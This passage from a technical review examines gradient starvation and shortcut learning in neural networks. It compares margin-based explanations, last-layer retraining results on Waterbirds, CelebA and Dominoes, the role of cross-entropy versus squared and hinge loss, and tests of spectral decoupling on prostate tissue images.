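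This shows that the theorem doesn't apply, but starvation could still occur outside its conditions. The derivation of SD also relies on weaker assumptions than the theorem, so both accounts of SD end with equal margins. They differ on when SD helps, because the cancellation of feature strengths requires at least as many weights as examples, whereas the proof that equal margins exclude the shortcut requires fewer weights than examples.

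The success of the other three losses does not decide between the accounts either. Each of these losses is a sum of terms that contain one margin each and have a minimum at a finite margin. If the weights can set the margins independently, the strengths of the kernel features drop out at the optimum, just as they do under SD. The kernel argument may therefore still explain why σ-damp and σ-stitch work, even though nobody derived them from the neural tangent kernel. A better test would be a penalty that evens out margins between ordinary examples and counterexamples but lets all of them grow without limit. It should work as well as SD if the problem is unequal margins, but not if the problem is vanishing residuals.

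The accounts differ on the effect of longer training. If the core feature is only learned slowly, as in the 2018 model, its share should keep rising. If the maximum-margin separator uses the shortcut, its share stops rising at some point. In the case with the private detail, with nine ordinary examples for every counterexample, the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the output as the core feature after the first step of gradient descent. Further training lowers that ratio to 20 but no further. The experiments so far cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because even doubling the number of steps hardly changes log t.

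The margin account adds most when the easy feature fails on some training examples. These counterexamples keep supplying gradient, so they should weaken starvation. Puli and colleagues show that this gradient need not go to the core feature, because a classifier can also fit the counterexamples by memorising their noise. The ordinary CelebA network seems to be an example, having apparently memorised the blond men in its training set. But once a network has memorised the counterexamples, their residuals shrink too, and the core feature again receives little gradient. Memorisation therefore explains equally well how starvation could persist despite counterexamples and how a network could rely on a shortcut without starvation.

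### Core features that vary

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that shortcut reliance can persist even when a penalty controls the margins. They study linear networks on data that form clusters, with large clusters for the examples that fit the shortcut and small ones for the counterexamples. If the cluster centres have length 1 and are at right angles, a network trained to the optimum with squared loss gives the direction of each centre a weight of size

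π / (v + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v the average variance within the clusters. Take a large cluster with 45% of the examples and a small one with 5%. If v is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If v is 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster counts for five times as much.

Lim and colleagues prove that SD leads to the same boundary as squared loss when its penalty becomes very strong. A strong penalty keeps the logits close to zero, where cross-entropy is nearly a straight line with slope −1/2. Up to a constant, the loss on each example is then

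−m/2 + (λ/2) · m² = (λ/2) · (m − 1/(2λ))²

This is a squared loss that draws every margin towards 1/(2λ). They also trained a small ReLU network on four clusters in the plane. With λ = 1, its decision boundary already matched the one from squared loss. They conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning.

A squared loss with the same target for every example already favors equal margins, so the result applies to cases where equal margins are impossible. In the linear perception task, the core feature has exactly the same strength in every example. But blond hair in photographs varies in shade, lighting and visibility, so a linear classifier that uses such a feature cannot give every portrait the same margin. Some inequality then remains even with margin control, and the majority, for whom the shortcut works, has the most influence on how it is distributed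 across examples.

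## The rival view that suppressed features are learned but hardly used

Starvation and the preference for large margins both explain why a network's output may depend little on its core features, but neither explanation settles whether those features are missing from the network or present but outweighed by others. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that they are usually present and that the problem is in the last layer, which combines the features into a logit. If so, refitting only that layer should fix the problem.

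### Refitting the last layer

In last-layer retraining, Kirichenko and colleagues discard a trained network's final linear layer, pass a second, smaller dataset through the rest of the network, and fit a logistic regression to the resulting activations. In the second dataset, every combination of label and shortcut value is equally common.

On Waterbirds, this means fitting 2,048 weights to about 500 images. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore penalise the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and average ten fits on different balanced subsets. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy is 87.7% instead of 92.9%. It also helps if the network has never seen the second dataset. When they refitted the layer on a balanced subset of the training images, worst-group accuracy was only 90.2%.

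The table gives worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks. The only new one is MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. The shortcut is to predict contradiction from negation words such as "never".

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Last layer refitted | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
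| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Changing one layer achieves about as much as training the whole network with group DRO.

However, all of these networks were pretrained. The image networks were ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the text networks were BERT models trained on books and Wikipedia. Starvation in later training cannot block the discovery of a feature that a network already learned in pretraining. For example, a network that can already recognise birds doesn't have to learn to do so from Waterbirds.

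### Birds on a grey background

To find out what such a network learns about birds, Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds on a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
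|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassifies most images in its worst group. But when the background is removed, it recognises birds almost as well as a network trained on birds alone. No layer was refitted for this test, so the network's own output must respond to the bird.

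Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logit for a whole image is close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. On a misleading image, the two contributions have opposite signs, and the larger one determines the prediction.

High accuracy on grey backgrounds rules out a missing bird feature, but not a starved one. In the 3:1 example, setting the strong cue to zero left the classifier only 61% confident, yet it still chose the correct class every time. A starved feature can classify correctly when nothing opposes it. Accuracy on grey backgrounds depends only on the sign of the bird's contribution, so it can't show whether starvation has reduced the size of that contribution.

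### Digits above photographs

In the other main experiment, Dominoes, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from random weights instead of using a pretrained network. Each image has a simple picture above a harder one, like those Shah and colleagues used. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half determines the label and comes in three versions: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. For each version, they trained with the top half matching the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

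When the correlation was 100%, worst-group accuracy was zero, so the network followed the top digit even when it indicated the wrong class. Replacing the top half with black pixels isn't a reliable test here, because a black square looks more like a 1 than a 0, since a 1 has fewer white pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the network's final activations, using balanced images. For the digits and the clothes, it recovered the core feature with high accuracy, even from the networks that had scored zero. For cars and trucks, it did so only when some training images broke the correlation.

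A control experiment in the paper's appendix considerably weakens that result as evidence against the claim that starved features "fail to be discovered". Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone, with no core feature to learn from, and then fitted the same kind of decoder to its activations on the full images. The decoder reached 92.5% on the digits 7 and 9, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles.

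With a perfect correlation, the networks trained on both halves clearly beat this control only on the digits, at 99% against about 92%. On the clothes and the vehicles, their results were comparable to the control's, so the decoder's success in those two cases is not evidence that the networks learned anything about the core feature from training on it. With correlations of 99% and 95%, the networks beat the control on all three versions.

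The evidence that suppressed features are learned nearly disappears when no training example contradicts the shortcut, and a few counterexamples are enough to bring it back. This pattern fits the starvation account better than the headline result does.

A test with coloured digits supports the same conclusion. A small convolutional network sorted digits into five classes, each with its own colour. After last-layer retraining, worst-group accuracy was 93.8% when colour had matched the class in 80% of the training images, 91.6% at 95%, 80.4% at 99.5% and 77.3% at 100%. A network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. The representation evidently contains much of the information needed to classify the digits, but it gets worse as colour becomes a more reliable shortcut.

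### Why decoding a feature does not prove learning

The classifier used for decoding is trained on its own labelled examples, so it may learn to use the activations in a way the network never did. A network that preserves most of the information in the image, but in scrambled form, can therefore score well on a decoding test without having learned the feature.

Untrained networks show how large this effect can be. Hermann and Lampinen used images of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. They could identify either letter more than 60% of the time from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, compared with 4.3% by guessing. They could also decode colour perfectly from the same untrained layer in their images of coloured shapes.

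The interpretation of a decoding score depends on the score from the untrained network. If a decoder recovers shape 80% of the time after training, the network may have improved from a baseline of 50% or declined from a baseline of 90%. Hermann and Lampinen found that features a task didn't require became harder to decode than they had been before training, although they stayed above chance. Such features are suppressed but still decodable, so a high score after training doesn't rule out suppression.

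For a pretrained network, the right baseline is the same network before it trains on the new task. Kirichenko and colleagues make this comparison on two benchmarks, using worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer.

| Training of the layers below | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| The benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |

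On Waterbirds, nearly all the useful features come from ImageNet pretraining. A network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds gets within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on Waterbirds does little better than guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the second network's failure to the size of the dataset, which has only about 4,800 training images. Starvation may also contribute, but the experiment doesn't distinguish its effect from that of a shortage of data.

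The result on CelebA was the opposite. The network, trained from random weights, scored 39.8% on its worst group, and refitting the last layer raised that to 85.0%. Because the network was not pretrained, this looks like the best evidence that ordinary training finds the core features. Fitting a decoder to an untrained ResNet-50 would show how much of the 85.0% came from training.

But gender is a weak shortcut for hair colour. Dark-haired women make up 44% of the portraits and blond women 14%, so a classifier given only a person's gender could do no better than label everyone dark-haired, which is right 85% of the time. To reach its average accuracy of 95.7%, the network had to use hair, because gender doesn't distinguish blond women from dark-haired women. The residuals on blond women stay high until it does. CelebA therefore shows that a network learns a core feature it needs, which is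 consistent with gradient starvation.

Pretraining also gives some support to the other side of the argument, because supervised training on ImageNet is itself ordinary training, and it produced features good enough for 88.7% on Waterbirds. In a large, varied collection of photographs, no single shortcut predicts most of the labels, so the network learns many useful features even if starvation suppresses some.

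### A feature the network has to compute

Hermann and Lampinen also studied a feature that a network cannot pass along unchanged. Their inputs were strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first half carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half carried a hard feature based on exclusive-or (XOR), where no single digit is informative and the network has to combine several. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the examples. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50%, which makes it useless, to 100%, and trained a five-layer network from scratch on 256 examples.

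The network learned the hard feature when the easy one was useless, but when the easy feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, the network relied more on it, even though the hard feature was more reliable. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the hard feature only from networks whose predictions depended on it, and more flexible, non-linear decoders did little better. But they could still decode the value of a single input about 80% of the time, even when that input was in a half that was irrelevant to the label. The network had kept information about the individual inputs that make up the hard feature, but had not combined it.

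Here the hard feature is absent, in the sense defined in the first section. The network learned it when the easy feature offered no help, so the network and the training set were adequate. Competition must explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't show that it worked through shrinking residuals. The network was small and the data artificial, but the contrast with Waterbirds is easy to understand. Shape and colour partly survive a pass through random layers, and pretraining on ImageNet provides bird features, whereas a network has to be trained on an XOR feature to acquire it.

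### Where group-robust training makes its gains

Group DRO concentrates on the examples where the shortcut fails, so it should build a better representation than ordinary training if ordinary training had starved the core features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) by refitting the last layer of networks trained with each method.

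On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After the last layer was refitted, ordinary training scored 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after refitting. Refitting did not improve the best group DRO networks, whose last layers were apparently already close to optimal.

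Early stopping and weight decay seem to act mainly on how the last layer weighs the features, which also fits this view. Izmailov and colleagues found that several methods lost worst-group accuracy late in training, but refitting the last layer largely removed the difference between training with and without early stopping. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting and the highest after it.

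All the networks in this comparison were pretrained. Izmailov and colleagues found that ImageNet features alone reached 88.2% on Waterbirds, so group DRO and ordinary training could differ by only a few points. With ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, training on Waterbirds raised the score only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

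Their satellite images provide a stronger test. These look nothing like ImageNet photographs, and training on them improved the representation of every network tested. Group-robust methods still gave no better features than ordinary training. But the shortcut in this dataset is the region of the world, and the task is to choose among 62 types of building or land use. Region alone probably predicts the type too weakly for starvation to do much harm.

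Izmailov and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s from random weights. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, these networks were not competitive with the pretrained ones, even after refitting. The gap was much smaller on CelebA. They left open whether any method can build clearly better features than ordinary training, and listed the work on gradient starvation among the approaches worth testing.

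### When training makes the features worse

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, dispute that ordinary training reliably improves core features. They started every run from ImageNet weights, varied the noise in the core feature and the shortcut, and compared decoding accuracy before and after training on a task. A feature's noise is the share of examples in which it disagrees with the training label.

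On a version of Dominoes with 25 combinations of noise, the effect of training ranged from a gain of 6.7 points to a loss of 12. Training helped when the core feature was less noisy than the shortcut and hurt when the core feature was much noisier. On Waterbirds, where the background is wrong in 5% of the training images, training raised worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points if the bird always matched the label, but lowered it by 5.5 points if the bird disagreed with the label in 10% of the images. On CelebA, the gain shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

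Noisy labels in the data used for refitting are unlikely to have caused the decline. Ye and colleagues also compressed the ImageNet features with principal component analysis, which uses no labels, and refitted a last layer on top. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.2% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% noise. With features that had been trained on the labels, it fell from 95.0% to 87.6%. Since noise barely affected the refitting step, the damage must have come from training. Their proposed method therefore freezes part of the pretrained representation and trains the rest.

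The theory behind this uses a two-layer linear network and squared loss. Let a² be the variance of the core noise and b² that of the shortcut noise. The best predictor on the training data gives the core feature the weight

b² / (a² + b²)

and the shortcut the remainder. Suppose that the network compresses both features into a single internal number with these proportions. If the core noise has half the standard deviation of the shortcut noise, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A new last layer can restore the core feature to full strength by multiplying by 1.25, which raises the shortcut's weight to only 0.25. If the core noise has twice the standard deviation, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Restoring the core feature then means multiplying by 5, and the shortcut, now useless, ends up with a weight of 4.

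This limits the claim of Kirichenko and colleagues, whose Waterbirds data had no core noise. It gives starvation little support, because the shortcut in this model follows the noisy training label and so carries information that the core feature lacks. A network benefits from using the shortcut whatever happens to the residuals. The theory also doesn't involve cross-entropy.

### Shortcuts that survive refitting

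Mixed features also cause problems in practice. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Almost half of the benign cases in the training data showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant cases did. Starting from a pretrained ResNet-50, they raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group, from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell from 94.3% to 77.7%.

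Le and colleagues then looked at individual neurons. The new last layer gave 96% of them no weight. Among those it kept, some responded to the lesion in images without a patch but switched to the patch when one was present. A last layer can only scale such a neuron's output as a whole. Le and colleagues inferred the switching from activation maps, which highlight the image regions a neuron responds to, and they caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

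The group accuracies also suggest that refitting may have introduced a shortcut of its own. No malignant images had patches, so Le and colleagues pasted patches onto some of them for refitting and testing. The original network classified 65.0% of these images correctly, about the same as for malignant images without a patch, so it may not have treated a pasted patch like a real one. After refitting, accuracy was 98.6% on malignant images with a pasted patch and 85.8% on those without. If a patch still counted as evidence for a benign lesion, it should have lowered accuracy. The new layer may instead have learned to recognise pasted patches.

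Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the remaining dependence more directly. They used Dominoes images, in which a digit is the shortcut and a photograph is the core feature. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The photograph's share of the total change measures how much the predictions depend on it. This share was 95.6% in a network trained without the shortcut correlation and 69.9% after ordinary training with it. Refitting the last layer raised the share to 81.6%, and refitting the last convolutional layer as well raised it only to 85.7%.

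Chew and Wang trace the problem to average pooling, a standard step in convolutional networks. Before this step, a network holds maps that each record how strongly one pattern appears at every location. Many maps responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another. Pooling averages each map into a single number, which mixes the two responses before the last layer receives them. When they replaced the average with a weighting of locations fitted on balanced data, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The network had learned the core feature in a usable form, but in the maps before pooling, which last-layer retraining cannot access.

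Researchers can also remove the shortcut directly from a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes doing this for seven ImageNet classes, including hummingbird and fireboat, by switching off one spurious internal feature for each class. This edit adds no new features, so it can help only if the network has already learned the core ones.

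Refitting also has only a partial effect on networks trained on ImageNet. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on images whose shape suggests one class and whose texture suggests another. When the network chose one of those two classes, it followed shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The gap may mean that most of the preference for texture lies below the last layer, though *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that such tests force a choice between two cues, ignore others such as colour, and fail to separate the most conspicuous cue from the one a network relies on. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that summarised the study, reliance on shape, texture and colour varies with the architecture, the training procedure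 and the type of image.

### A last layer can be starved too

When core features are present but hardly used, something must have kept their weights in the last layer small. That layer is a linear classifier ordinarily trained with cross-entropy, so the 3:1 example applies to it if the two cues are activations instead of raw inputs. In that example, the weak cue is available from the start, but its weight is only 0.46 when the classifier reaches 99% confidence.

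Last-layer retraining on a balanced dataset would repair this classifier completely. Half of the inputs in such a dataset are the label times (3, 1), and the other half are the label times (−3, 1). The two halves pull the strong cue's weight in opposite directions, so if it starts at zero, it stays there. The weak cue's weight grows, reaching 4.6 at 99% confidence. The repair shows that the weak cue was available, which was never in doubt, but doesn't explain why the first fit made so little use of it.

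The refitting procedure also removes the size difference that the example depends on. Before fitting the new layer, Kirichenko and colleagues rescale every activation to the same standard deviation, which would turn the 3:1 ratio into 1:1. A weak activation then becomes as easy to use as a strong one, so a high score after refitting doesn't show that the feature was strong enough to compete in the original network.

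The small weights could have other explanations. The preference for large margins that Puli and colleagues blame would also act on the last layer. And if the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time while some birds are hard to make out, giving the background some weight improves the training predictions.

For networks that are pretrained or whose training data contain counterexamples, the evidence in this section counts heavily against the claim by Pezeshki and colleagues that predictive features "fail to be discovered". When a very reliable shortcut is present, the claim still stands for hard features such as the XOR feature and perhaps the cars and trucks in Dominoes. The evidence does not affect their 2021 theorem, because the theorem concerns only under-weighted features.

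In a network that starts from random weights, the two kinds of suppression may also be connected. If the activations are h₁, h₂ and so on, and the last layer gives them the weights v₁, v₂ and so on, the gradient for a weight θ in an earlier layer is

dL/dθ = −r · y · Σₖ vₖ · ∂hₖ/∂θ

An activation with a small weight vₖ contributes little to this sum, even before the residual r shrinks. The earlier layers therefore receive only a weak gradient for improving a feature that the last layer hardly uses, and while the feature stays crude, its weight in the last layer grows little. Pretraining avoids this problem by supplying a feature that is already well developed, which is why a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognise the birds in Waterbirds after training on images where the background alone would have been enough to predict the label.

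## Whether cross-entropy is the cause

*Gradient Starvation* attributes starvation to cross-entropy. It cites earlier studies of networks trained with squared loss, in which each kernel feature is learned independently of the others, and argues that cross-entropy removes this independence. But the informal argument for starvation applies to many losses, because it requires only that all the features in an example share an error that shrinks as the network gets the example right.

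For any loss that depends only on the margin, the residual is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to the margin. It scales each example's gradient, as it does under cross-entropy.

| Loss | Formula | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 1 / (1 + exp(m)), always positive |
| Hinge loss | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 below a margin of 1, then 0 |
| Squared loss | (1 − m)² / 2 | 1 − m, negative above a margin of 1 |

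### Kernel features under squared loss

With squared loss and weight decay, the kernel features do not interact at all. The rotation U preserves sums of squares, so the total error over the examples can also be written over the features:

Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ)² = Σⱼ (kⱼ − zⱼ)², where kⱼ = Σᵢ uᵢⱼ

The constant kⱼ is the sum of feature j's loadings, which the data and the untrained network determine. Weight decay adds (λ/2) · zⱼ²/sⱼ² for each feature, so each response has a minimisation problem of its own, with the solution

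zⱼ* = kⱼ · sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ)

No other feature's strength appears in this formula, so the derivative that defines starvation is exactly zero. This holds for any number of features and any coupling, whereas the theorem on starvation covers two features with a small coupling. The network also learns each feature independently during training. Without weight decay, the gap between zⱼ and kⱼ shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to sⱼ². The network therefore learns weak features late, but strong features do not delay them.

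In the two-example case with λ = 1, the weak feature has a strength of 2 and its loadings add up to 0.2. Its response is therefore 0.2 · 4/5 = 0.16 for any s₁. The next table compares this response with the earlier cross-entropy values and the corresponding values for hinge loss.

| Strength s₁ | z₂, cross-entropy | z₂, hinge loss | z₂, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.209 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
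| 4 | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 6 | 0.155 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 0.160 |

Hinge loss has no effect on the weak feature until s₁ reaches about 6.1, and then starves it more severely than cross-entropy does. Below that value, both examples end at a margin of exactly 1. Above it, the strong feature raises example 1's margin above 1, where the residual is zero, so that example stops influencing the weights.

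When an example's margin is too large, squared loss gives it a negative residual, which pulls the margin back down. The weak feature counts against example 1, so training uses it to lower that example's margin, and at s₁ = 20 about a third of the feature's response serves only this purpose. Cross-entropy is therefore not the only loss that starves kernel features. Squared loss avoids starvation by penalising margins that are too large.

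### Cues that always occur together

In the 3:1 example, by contrast, the imbalance does not depend on cross-entropy. Every input is its label times (3, 1), so the gradient of any loss of the margin is a multiple of (3, 1). The loss determines only the multiple, so the strong cue always contributes nine times as much as the weak one. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) proves the underlying rule for a linear model with cross-entropy, that the gradient is always a weighted sum of the training inputs. The proof also works for squared and hinge loss, which change only the coefficients in that sum. A logit penalty also changes only the coefficients, and weight decay shrinks both weights in proportion.

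The optimiser can change the split, though. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so here it would raise both weights equally and reduce the ratio of the contributions from 9:1 to 3:1.

Squared loss even makes the competition permanent. Training ends at a margin of 1, with 0.9 from the strong cue and 0.1 from the weak one. The weak cue would have supplied the whole margin on its own. The residual is then zero, so more training changes nothing, whereas under cross-entropy the weak cue's weight would keep growing, however slowly. If the strong cue has size B, the weak cue's weight ends at 1/(B² + 1), so doubling B from 3 to 6 lowers it from 0.1 to 0.027. A stronger cue therefore reduces the use of a weaker one under squared loss, even though no kernel feature starves another.

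These results are compatible because the two cues belong to the same kernel feature. Squared loss stops kernel features from affecting each other, but it doesn't change the mixture of cues inside each one.

When cues are spread over several kernel features, learning those features independently does not guarantee balanced use of the cues either. In the bicycle example, squared loss without weight decay brings both photographs to a margin of 1. The bell's weight rises to about 0.27 during training and then falls back to zero, which is also where it ends under spectral decoupling. The network unlearns this reliable cue even though both kernel features approach their targets independently throughout. Hinge loss, which does not penalize large margins, leaves the bell with a weight of one third.

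### Overshadowing and blocking

Psychologists described this kind of competition long before deep learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue such as a tone predicts an outcome such as a shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, in *A Theory of Pavlovian Conditioning* (1972), proposed that on each trial the associative strength V of every cue present changes by

ΔV = a · b · (M − V_total)

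Here a is the salience of the cue, b is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and M is the greatest strength the outcome can support. V_total is the combined strength of all the cues present, so the cues share one prediction error. In a linear classifier, gradient descent on squared loss follows the same rule if V is a cue's contribution to the margin and a is the square of the cue's size.

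The model explains overshadowing, in which an animal learns less about the weaker of two cues when they appear together than it would from that cue alone. With saliences of 9 and 1, the strengths end at 90% and 10% of M, the same split as in the 3:1 example.

It also explains blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats in the 1960s. A rat first learns that one cue predicts a shock, then gets that cue together with a new one. Because the old cue already predicts the shock, little error remains, and the rat learns little about the new cue. In a linear classifier, blocking is complete under squared loss but only partial under cross-entropy. Under squared loss, a weak cue added after the strong cue alone has brought the margin to 1 receives no gradient. Under cross-entropy, if the classifier is already 99% confident from the strong cue, the weak cue starts with a residual of 0.01 and gains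 weight slowly.

The same shared error appears in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), which uses a linear model of features inside a network, with squared loss, to study how networks forget earlier tasks. The update to a feature depends on how well it predicts the label, minus what all the features active at the same time already contribute to the output. If the other features already account for the label, a perfectly predictive feature receives no update. Both models show that cues can compete without cross-entropy, though neither is evidence about how much starvation occurs in deep networks.

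### What the published comparisons test

The 2018 paper compares cross-entropy with hinge loss, but it does not compare how much starvation occurs under each. In a small experiment, Tachet des Combes and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new samples that resemble its training data, and got much better samples with hinge loss. They also compared learning speed theoretically. When a class consists of one repeated input, the logit grows exponentially under hinge loss until it reaches 1, while under cross-entropy it eventually grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time.

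The starvation theorem is proved only for cross-entropy. However, its central inequality requires only that the residuals are never negative and never grow with the margin, and hinge loss meets both conditions. Under hinge loss, with the same assumptions about the starting weights, if training stops when the common feature alone gives a margin of 1, the rare feature alone gives a margin no larger than its frequency. For example, if a bell appears in a tenth of the photographs, the bell alone would give a margin of at most 0.1.

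Shah and colleagues also use hinge loss in their proof of simplicity bias, which *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes as the tendency to learn only the simplest features that solve a task. Part of the proof shows that, with high probability, every example still has a margin below 1 at the training steps it covers, so all the residuals are still 1. A network can therefore favour a simple feature before any residual has shrunk, and shrinking gradients cannot explain that part of the preference.

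In an appendix to *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues consider using squared loss for classification. They see choosing the target as the main obstacle, because some pictures of cats show more cat-like features than others. They cite work by Hui and Belkin as evidence that squared loss makes networks more robust, and conjecture that it does so by avoiding starvation.

Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, trained the same architectures with both losses on 28 language, speech and vision tasks. Squared loss was at least as accurate on 22 of them. It did best on language and speech, while cross-entropy had a slight edge on vision, where its only large advantage was with EfficientNet on ImageNet. The result for squared loss is more impressive because Hui and Belkin mostly kept settings that earlier work had tuned for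 cross-entropy, changing the learning rate and, for tasks with many classes, the scale of the loss.

But these were standard benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which do not test what happens when a shortcut stops working. The robustness Hui and Belkin report is lower sensitivity to the random starting weights. Their results also weigh somewhat against the conjecture that starvation protects against overfitting, since accuracy on ordinary test data usually stayed the same or rose under squared loss.

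In recent theory on shortcuts, cross-entropy contributes to the problem but is not the only cause. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, where one input is the shortcut and an exclusive-or of two others is the core feature. The network learns the shortcut first. Its margins on the majority of examples then become so large that learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. They also describe an earlier analysis that found early learning of spurious features under squared loss. Lim and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, discussed in the previous two sections, likewise derive shortcut reliance under squared loss.

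*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) directly compares cross-entropy with squared loss, though for common and rare classes instead of shortcut and core features. The model learns the classes one after another under both losses, and more slowly under squared loss. The paper applies squared loss to the predicted probabilities, which multiplies the gradient by a factor proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. With two classes, the gradient from an example at 99% confidence is 0.08% of its size at 50% confidence, compared with 2% under cross-entropy. Squared loss on probabilities should therefore make starvation worse, so any test of the conjecture has to apply squared loss to the logits.

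Even within the cross-entropy family, small changes to the loss can matter. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) uses a linear model with a spurious feature to compare VS-loss, which multiplies the logits by adjustable factors, with LA-loss, which only adds adjustable constants. With VS-loss, a bound on the worst-group error can become exponentially small as the model grows, but the error with LA-loss does not vanish when the groups are imbalanced and the spurious correlation is strong.

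In that setting, the well-tuned VS-loss gives the training examples logits of fixed sizes, as a squared loss with the same targets would. Hui and Belkin cite a related proof that hinge and squared loss produce the same classifier in some models with more weights than examples. The two-example case shows how this can happen, since for s₁ up to about 6, hinge loss puts both margins at exactly 1, as squared loss without weight decay does. So an experiment on a very large model might find no difference between two losses even if their residuals behave differently in general.

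### An experiment to separate the explanations

A direct test could use Hermann and Lampinen's images, in which colour and shape can each predict every label. One would train networks from random weights with the same optimiser, some with cross-entropy and others with squared loss on the logits. For each loss, a control group would train on images with random colours. How much more the control group's predictions depend on shape than the main group's would measure how strongly a predictive colour suppresses the use of shape. Squared loss should remove most of this suppression if cross-entropy is the cause, but the suppression should remain if a shared error is enough to produce it.

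Training with a very high-threshold hinge loss would also test whether shrinking residuals matter at all. As long as no example reaches the threshold, every residual stays at its starting value, so learning colour cannot reduce the gradient for shape through the residual. In the 3:1 example, the weak cue's weight would then grow as fast with the strong cue present as it does alone, though the 9:1 split would remain. If a useful colour cue still reduced a deep network's use of shape under this loss, something other than shrinking residuals would have to be the cause, such as early layers adapting to colour at the expense of shape.

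## Whether spectral decoupling works, and for what reason

Spectral decoupling could be useful even if it solves some problem other than gradient starvation. Its inventors' experiments don't settle whether it works or whether it does so by reducing starvation, partly because the inventors used knowledge of the shortcut when tuning for their most striking results. Other groups have tested the penalty on medical images and shared benchmarks.

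### Squares cut out of tissue images

In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise prostate cancer in small tiles cut from scanned tissue slides. For each comparison, they trained five networks with spectral decoupling and five with weight decay.

The first experiment used an artificial shortcut. The researchers cut 16 small squares out of 25% of the benign training tiles and 2.5% of the cancerous ones, so that ten out of eleven tiles with squares were benign. In the test images, every cancerous tile had squares and no benign tile did. A control group of networks trained on tiles that all had squares, which made the squares uninformative.

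| Training | Accuracy | Cancerous tiles detected |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 75.2% | 52.3% |
| SD | 83.7% | 71.5% |
| Weight decay, squares in every training tile | 87.5% | 83.2% |

Plain SD made no difference here. The variant that pulls the logits towards a constant γ, with separate settings for each class, did produce a gain, but only after an extensive search. Pohjonen and colleagues ran that search on the test data, and small changes to the final settings removed much of the gain. They present the result only as showing that SD can offer some control over what a network learns.

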